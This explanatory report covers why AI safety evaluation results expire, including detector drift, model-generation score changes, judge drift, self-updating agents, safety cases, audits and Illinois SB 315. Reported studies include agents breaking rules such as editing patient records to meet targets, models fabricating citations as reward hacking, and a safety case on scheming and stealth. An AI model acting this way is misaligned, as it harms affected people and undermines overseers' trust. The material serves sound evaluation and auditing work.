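The third condition keeps a change in the class mix from being mistaken for drift, a problem Verma had when testing fake-news detectors on new subjects. Under these conditions, app detectors with excellent published scores did much worse, and their scores fell further as the test apps got newer.

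*TESSERACT* summarizes the decline with the area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive periods,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Suppose the company freezes its filter and measures detection rates of 92%, 90%, 85% and 79% over the next four months. The AUT is (91 + 87.5 + 82)/3, or 86.8%. The monthly figures should appear beside it, because a filter that stayed at 86.8% throughout would have the same AUT but a much better outlook.

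Detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) have the same problem. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues collected ten months of dated conversations between users and chatbots. Detectors trained at one point did worse against later jailbreaks. Retraining the detector every week on new conversations it had labeled itself cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

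This result suggests that the later jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to adapt to them step by step. The method would be riskier against an entirely new kind of attack, because the detector would label such prompts harmless and the next round of training would reinforce that error. An auditor can check for this only with labels from another source.

A split by date can't by itself show why performance fell, because later prompts may come from a different website or a different group of annotators. The auditor can compare old and new prompts from the same source, or have one annotator relabel a mixture of both without seeing the dates.

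### New versions on an old test

Developers often quote a safety score for a family of models after releasing a newer member. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether such scores still hold for the newer model. They tested 12 *checkpoints* (fixed versions of a model's weights), each with at most 12 billion parameters. These were three successive generations from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each checkpoint answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three prompt wordings. They averaged the scores over the three wordings and compared each generation with the next, which gave 40 score changes (4 families × 2 generation changes × 5 benchmarks).

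The mean absolute change was 8.00 percentage points. Nineteen of the 40 changes were declines, so a newer model was almost as likely to score lower as higher.

Because absolute changes can't be negative, their average will be above zero even if all the changes are due to chance. Fan and colleagues therefore calculated a reference null, the average they would expect from sampling noise alone. For each combination of family, benchmark and wording, they pooled the three generations into one success rate. They drew simulated scores for all three generations from a binomial distribution with that rate, and repeated this 5,000 times. The simulated averages had a mean of 2.22 points, and 99.9% of them were below 3.30.

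This null is only approximate. The checkpoints chose their most likely answer every time, so an unchanged checkpoint would get nearly the same score if tested again. The 2.22 points are closer to the difference expected if each checkpoint had answered its own random set of questions. The simulation also treats the three wordings as independent. If the two extra wordings added no information, the null would grow by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, which is still less than half the observed change.

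The average held up when Fan and colleagues removed parts of the data:

| Analysis | Mean absolute change, in points |
|---|---|
| All results | 8.00 |
| Unreadable answers counted as wrong | 8.93 |
| Leaving out one benchmark at a time | 6.36 to 8.89 |
| Leaving out one family at a time | 6.89 to 9.43 |
| Only pairs with the same number of parameters | 7.68 |

The change varies widely, however. Calculated from the published scores, the mean change is 11.3 points for Qwen, 8.6 for Yi, 8.3 for Gemma and 3.7 for Mistral. BBQ, the social-bias test, has a mean change of 14.6 points, more than twice the average of the other four benchmarks. The median of the 40 changes is 5.7 points, and the four largest account for a third of the total. The overall average of about eight points per release would therefore be a poor forecast for any particular model.

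Part of the change may also come from how the program extracts answers. One of the three wordings has the model reason first, and the program takes the last option letter in the reply. But replies are cut off after 64 tokens (words or parts of words), so if a new generation writes longer explanations, the program may take a letter from the middle of the reasoning. Fan and colleagues did not store answers to individual questions, so nobody can check this from the published results.

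The missing answers also rule out the most obvious check, which is to repeat the comparison on a different split. Fan and colleagues tested all 12 checkpoints on the same 200 questions per benchmark, drawn with one seed, and acknowledge that they did not measure how much the choice of questions affects the results. A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. New questions probably wouldn't erase an average change of 8 points over 40 comparisons, but they could easily reverse some of the smaller changes.

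#### How many verdicts flip?

A change in score matters most when it crosses a pass mark. Fan and colleagues counted such flips using the median score on each benchmark as the pass mark. Their table of scores also makes it possible to try other pass marks. These are the scores on their version of XSTest:

| Family | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 51.6% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
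| Qwen | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Mistral | 73.5% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemma | 64.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

With a pass mark of 60%, the verdict changes in one of the eight steps from one generation to the next, when Yi goes from failing to passing. It changes in three steps at 65%, in five at 70.4% (the median of the 12 scores), and in none at 50% or 80%.

The number of flips is high partly because the pass mark is set at the median. This puts six checkpoints on each side, so randomly shuffling the 12 scores would put two neighbours on opposite sides with probability 6/11, giving an average of 4.4 flips in eight steps. Two of the five observed flips are Mistral's. Its score fell by 3.3 points and then rose by 0.4, and at least the second change is well within sampling error. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pass mark and how far the scores are from it.

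The XSTest figures are also weak evidence of how these models treat real users. The original benchmark measures needless refusals, but in the version used here the model answers yes or no, and its answer is compared with a label derived from the type of prompt. Four of the study's five benchmarks differ from their standard form.

#### Successors under pressure to meet a target

The same question arises for larger models acting as agents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible, and the agent can edit the patients' records. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that encourages it. Four AI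 judges rate the agent's conduct from 0 to 5, and a run counts as misaligned if the median rating is at least 3.

The researchers compared nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios:

| Model family | Old rate | New rate | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
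| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

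The rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the rises for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. With nine comparisons, one such interval could easily arise by chance. After a rough correction for this, the Grok result remains clear (p about 0.001) and the GPT result is borderline (p about 0.055).

The judges also differed slightly between old and new versions. To prevent favouritism, Li and colleagues excluded GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 as judges of their own runs, which left three judges for each, while all four apparently scored the predecessors. The exclusion changed the verdict from safe to misaligned in three runs per model. With all four judges, GPT-5.5's rate would have been 17.5%, a rise of about 11 points instead of 15. Grok's rate would have risen 19 points instead of 23. Both rates still rise, but about a quarter of the GPT rise depends on the choice of judges.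 Rescoring each predecessor with its successor's three judges would remove the mismatch.

### When the judge changes

A judge can also change during a single study. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used an AI judge with web search to check citations that language models had written. It labelled 31,980 of them as real, fabricated or unverifiable. The records had no timestamps, but they were stored in the order of judging, and in that order the results fall into three stages:

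| Stage | Citations | Judged without any checking | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

In the second stage, the judge often skipped its searches. It resumed them in the third, but the share of fabricated verdicts stayed high. The mix of models, subjects and prompts in each stage was within 1.3 points of the overall mix, which suggested that the change was in the judge. However, each stage used different citations, and these might have differed in some way that nobody had recorded.

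Naboulsi therefore had the judge relabel 500 of the citations, 250 from each of the first two stages, using the same prompt files. The verdict changed for about 17% of the first-stage citations and 16% of the second-stage citations.

Although these rates are similar, the direction of the changes differs. In the first-stage sample, the number of fabricated verdicts rose from 83 to 111 of 250, or by 11 percentage points, so a change in the judge can explain most of the 13-point rise between the first and third stages. In the second-stage sample, the number rose only from 112 to 117. Nearly all the changes involved the unverifiable label, and just 9 of the 500 citations switched directly between real and fabricated. Naboulsi did not have the judge repeat its work immediately, so some of the changes may be random. But randomness alone would be unlikely to turn 29 unverifiable verdicts into fabricated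 ones and only 3 the other way.

None of this shows that the judge got worse, since it may have become better at establishing that a source doesn't exist. Naboulsi labelled some citations by hand and agreed with the judge on 86% of the 71 from the first stage and 73% of the 30 from the second, a difference that could be due to chance. No one else labelled the citations.

The study's main comparison, between prompts that ask for citations and prompts that don't, was less exposed to this problem because every stage contained both. Naboulsi also tested whether the shift had affected some kinds of prompt more than others. The p-value was 0.04 partway through the judging and 0.12 on the full data, so a small bias remains possible.

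A company that judged its old model's answers in January and its new model's answers in July could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model. To avoid this, it could have the judge label both sets in July, in random order and without the names of the models. It could also keep a fixed set of answers and have the judge label them again at each test. Any change in the rate on those answers would come from the judge.

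### Systems that change themselves

Some AI agents rewrite their own instructions, notes or tools as they work. The system under test may then differ from the one that took the same test an hour earlier, even if the underlying model's weights are the same. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, deal with this by saving frozen copies, or snapshots, of the agent. They test snapshots on tasks that the agent has never used to update itself, including new tasks from the same source and tasks from other subjects. A further set repeats earlier tasks to find out whether the agent has lost any abilities. If A₀ is the first snapshot and A_T the last, the loss is

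forgetting = max(0, score of A₀ on the repeated tasks − score of A_T on them)

This measure has the same weakness as an average of absolute changes. It counts losses but replaces gains with zero, so noise alone produces apparent forgetting. If the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points, an agent that has lost nothing will show about 2 points of forgetting on average. Reporting the signed difference avoids this bias.

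Zheng and colleagues compared three self-updating methods on computer tasks and exam questions, which test ability rather than safety. Only one method improved on validation tasks, new tasks and other subjects alike. Some snapshots' gains were lost after later updates, so a test result from one snapshot can't be assumed to hold for the next.

A self-updating agent can also be tested on several splits. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, studied a program that improves an agent's performance on questions about long chat histories. The program looks at the agent's mistakes on 50 questions and proposes a change, usually to the agent's prompt. It keeps the change if the agent does better on those questions and no worse on 100 others. Nakajima ran the whole process on five different splits:

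| Seed | Before | After | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 101 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

All five results are positive, but only two are significant on their own, and only seed 5 is still significant after correcting for five tests. The splits come from the same pool of 500 questions, so two sets of 100 share about 20 questions on average. The 100 questions also helped decide which changes to keep, so they are validation items rather than an untouched test. This probably had little effect, because only 2 of the 16 changes that reached this stage failed it. As with a filter retrained on each split, the table describes the improvement process rather than any one agent. Nakajima also built the software that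 the paper promotes, and the results come from a memory benchmark, not a safety test.

In the run with seed 101, the program accepted six changes, each of which had done no worse than the version before it, yet the final agent was only one point better than the first. A series of individually acceptable changes could also reduce safety. If a company lets each update lower its filter's detection rate by up to one point, ten updates could lower it by ten points without breaking the rule. Each new version should therefore be compared with the original version as well as the one just before it.

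In the survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between testing one state of a system, one accepted update, a sequence of updates, and the descendants that inherit its data or skills. They also warn of evaluator drift, in which the standard for judging updates changes along with the system. This can happen when an agent rates its own work and learns from the ratings. If it gradually becomes more lenient, its scores will rise even if its behaviour doesn't improve. An auditor could detect this by having a fixed outside judge score every snapshot of the agent on the same tasks and comparing those scores with the agent's own.

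## How long does a safety claim stay valid, and what must be published to check it?

The company tested one version of its filter on one set of prompts, but its customers will rely on the filter for months, through updates to the filter and to the chatbot behind it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power justify such reliance with a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation.

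### What a benchmark result contributes

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the invented filter, the claim might be that a customer's chatbot is safe enough for public use with the filter in front of it. The 92% detection rate is evidence. The argument also depends on premises that the test didn't check: that the public's prompts resemble the test prompts, that every prompt goes through the filter at a threshold of 0.50, and that the chatbot itself refuses most of the harmful prompts that get through.

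A correct test result can give only weak support to a safety claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's 2025 safety argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. For each ability, the reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacks it on the tested tasks, but weak evidence that the model lacks it in deployment.

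Sampling error weakens the support further. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for deployment decisions in which a claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound stays within a limit set before the test. The invented filter's interval extends to a miss rate of about 15%, above the 10% that its pass mark allows, so the claim would be "unresolved" on the day of the test.

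### Which changes withdraw the result

Some changes make the 92% itself out of date. Others leave it intact but break the argument built on it:

| Change | The 92% detection rate | The claim that the chatbot is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's weights or threshold | Describes a filter no longer in use | Needs a new filter test |
| Chatbot's weights | Still holds | Needs a new test of how the chatbot handles prompts the filter misses |
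| System prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) | Still holds | Needs the same test, since refusals may change |
| Tools, such as web browsing | Holds for users' prompts, but not for text from web pages | Needs tests with hidden instructions |
| Permissions, such as issuing refunds | Still holds | Needs a new estimate of the harm one miss can do |
| Other safeguards, such as human review | Still holds | Fails if it relied on reviewers who are no longer there |
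| Users | May not hold for the new users' prompts | Needs a test on their prompts |

Srivastava turns this into a procedure. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
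| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone repeats the test, though it can support an existing approval up to a fixed deadline. If the evidence has no list of dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

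The procedure saves work because the company wouldn't have to retest an unchanged filter when the chatbot model changes. However, someone has to judge the size of each change in advance, and a ten-word edit to a system prompt may look like a patch but have a large effect on behaviour. Srivastava also doesn't cover how small patches add up, except to tell organizations to set their own limit. No one has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

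### Expiry by date and expiry on change

A safety claim could expire on a fixed date or when the system changes. How well each rule works depends on how often the developer updates the model:

| Rule | Model updated weekly | Model updated yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Expires after six months | The tested version is about 26 updates old by then | The midyear retest uses the same weights, but can include new attacks |
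| Expires on any change in the weights | The claim lasts one week | The claim lasts a year, even if attackers find a way around the safeguards in the first month |
| Expires on material change | Someone must decide what is material, and small changes can add up | The claim lasts a year unless outside events also count as changes |

For the model updated weekly, dating a safety claim is not enough, because scores can move by several points between versions. But retesting after every update would require 15,548 trials a year, since by Srivastava's figures it takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%.

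It would also produce many false alarms. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, would fail at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time, or in roughly 13 weeks of the year. A developer who reran the test after each failure until it passed could pass by luck. A better plan is to run a larger test or set the rule for follow-up tests in advance.

Expiry on change works well for the yearly model's weights but misses changes in the outside world. Srivastava combines the two rules, so a review is due when the evidence reaches its expiry date or something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. For both models, this is better than either rule alone, provided the list of changes includes new attacks and new kinds of users.

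### Google DeepMind's four-month window

Google DeepMind's safety case applies to the tested model and its "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable.

The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on a related assumption. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk, and sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level, though they may pass the alert threshold.

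Whether this is safe depends on the size of the buffer and the speed of progress. Let A be the alert threshold, L the critical level, g the rise in capability per month, and T the number of months until the next test. A model just below the alert threshold leads to successors that stay below the critical level only if

T < (L − A)/g

Suppose that A is 60, L is 80, and capability rises by 4 points a month. The buffer then lasts five months, long enough for a four-month interval. At 6 points a month, it lasts only 3.3 months. If the test understated the model's ability by 5 points, perhaps because of an unsuitable prompt format, the buffer would last 3.75 months even at the slower rate. The sensitivity of the original score to the test's design therefore affects how long the claim stays valid.

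Four months is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress. METR's time horizons measure a different ability, but they have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown about 90% every four months.

Barrett and colleagues worry most that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking. Situational awareness helps an agent do useful work, and stealth draws on creativity and planning, which customers want. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, which events require a new assessment, and which model versions and uses the case covers.

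Six reviewers spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. If they had started on the day it appeared, only one of the four months for which it was valid would have remained when they finished. Full-time reviewers could work faster, but four months still leaves little time for outside criticism to affect decisions.

In Google DeepMind's defence, the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve deployment or published it as research, and they applied the stricter standards suited to a deployment decision. They also praised the company for publishing the case and described the gaps in it as typical of the field.

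### Proposals for continuous assurance

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and it rests on four kinds of support:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes.
- Safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Indicators measured continuously stay within limits declared in advance.
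- Records show that someone revalidated and approved the updated case.

The benchmark condition is too easy to meet with a small test. If the old filter caught 92 of 100 harmful prompts and the new one caught 86 of a different 100, the difference would not be significant (p ≈ 0.17), even though the new filter's measured rate is below the pass mark. The limits on the indicators might catch this, but only if the company chose them well.

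A *non-inferiority* test is stricter because the developer has to show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use one in another of their patterns. If the margin is 3 points and the two filters are equally good, the company would need about 1,000 harmful prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing. Testing both versions on the same prompts would usually reduce that number.

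Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the reviewers' inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. Lee and colleagues call the new process no worse and slightly better. Treating the two rates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −3.5 to +3.1 points for the difference. That is within their 5-point tolerance but doesn't support "slightly better". The result would also need rechecking if OpenAI changed the model, and Lee and colleagues warn that providers can do so without notice.

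*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check some parts of a company more often than others. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, such as a model's behaviour and configuration. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and would lose its status if any of them changed materially.

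This suits a model that is updated weekly better than an annual report does, but most of it doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. Such a model could change three times during that audit. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, and they can detect cherry-picked results. Certificates that lapse automatically belong to the third level, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today and possible by early 2027 at best. They also acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require recertification.

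### What an outsider needs

None of these arrangements lets an outsider check a headline result unless the developer keeps and shares the right records:

| Record | Analysis it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Result for each item, with an identifier | Confidence intervals, resampling, and comparisons of two versions on the same items |
| Split identifiers, with each item's template, topic and source | Checks for overlap between training and test items, and grouped splits |
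| Seeds | Exact recomputation, and a check on whether the published seed gave an unusual result |
| Raw scores before thresholding | Other decision thresholds, AUROC, and the number of items close to the threshold |
| Judge's version, prompt and ratings | Other cut-offs, a repeat with the same judge, and tests for judge drift |
| Checkpoint, configuration and test date | A check that the tested system is the one in use, and crossed comparisons between versions |

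The stored answers are enough for many analyses of a fixed-sample result, but an auditor of a fitted result also needs the training items and the code to retrain the system.

Some missing records can't be recreated later, such as the individual answers in Fan and colleagues' study of model generations. Readers can't do any of these analyses with only a published rate, like the 98.76% harmless response rate for Claude Opus 4.1. Without the number of prompts, they can't calculate a confidence interval either.

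Companies that build products on other developers' models have a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

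### Does publishing the items spoil the test?

The main objection to full disclosure is that developers may train on published test items, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the internet. One benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) considers a prompt valid only until he has shared it, and gives each dataset he publishes an estimated expiry date.

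This is a strong objection to publishing the prompts, but most of the list doesn't require them. The invented company could publish a table with one row per prompt, giving a hashed identifier, the template number, the split, the label and the filter's score. An outsider could then try other thresholds, calculate intervals that allow for related prompts, and compare two versions of the filter item by item.

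Hashes reveal exact copies of a prompt but not near-copies, so the outsider has to trust the template numbers. Someone could also hash likely prompts and look for matches, unless the company adds a secret key to the calculation. No one can check a label without reading the prompt, and three wrong labels would be enough to reverse the filter's verdict.

Those checks require someone independent to see the test items. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments where auditors can run private tests that the developer can't observe. Developers would also promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could add canary data, distinctive text that helps reveal later whether a model has trained on the test. A model's ability to complete the canary text is good evidence of contamination, but the test may still have leaked if the model can't,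 since a developer could have removed the canary before training.

Private tests require the public to trust the auditor instead of the developer. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing test items after retiring them, so that outsiders can at least check old claims in full. That wouldn't suit dangerous material, such as detailed questions about biological weapons.

Even a private test needs updating, and few developers of public benchmarks seem to update theirs. Of the five people Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026, only the one who sets expiry dates regularly updates his benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. They lacked the time, money or new data, and one had lost the incentive because he didn't know whether anyone used his benchmark.

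Participants who worked in industry said they based real decisions on internal evaluations, which change constantly and draw on user logs, feedback and deliberate attacks. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the field. But if this practice is common, the tests that best reflect current use are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies rarely share them.

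### Independent audits become law in Illinois

Legislators have started to require outside checks. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), laws in California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The Illinois law also requires independent verification. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on July 6, 2026.

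The act combines both kinds of expiry. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must update their safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. They must also publish a transparency report, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

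The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden and to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Hoodline, writing before the governor signed the bill, gave 2027 as the start of the audits.

If no single weekly update counts as a substantial modification, a model could change about fifty times between two audits without requiring a new transparency report. A limit on cumulative change, of the kind Srivastava recommends, would close this gap.

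Skadden describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. Such an audit could confirm that a company ran every test its framework promised, even if one of the results would flip under a different split or judge. Whether auditors test for that sensitivity will probably depend on what the framework says about evaluation and how much access they get.

According to Hoodline, developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as the model is in use plus five years, send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish redacted versions. These reports record the auditor's conclusions, but an investigator recomputing a safety result years later would also need the item-level scores behind it.
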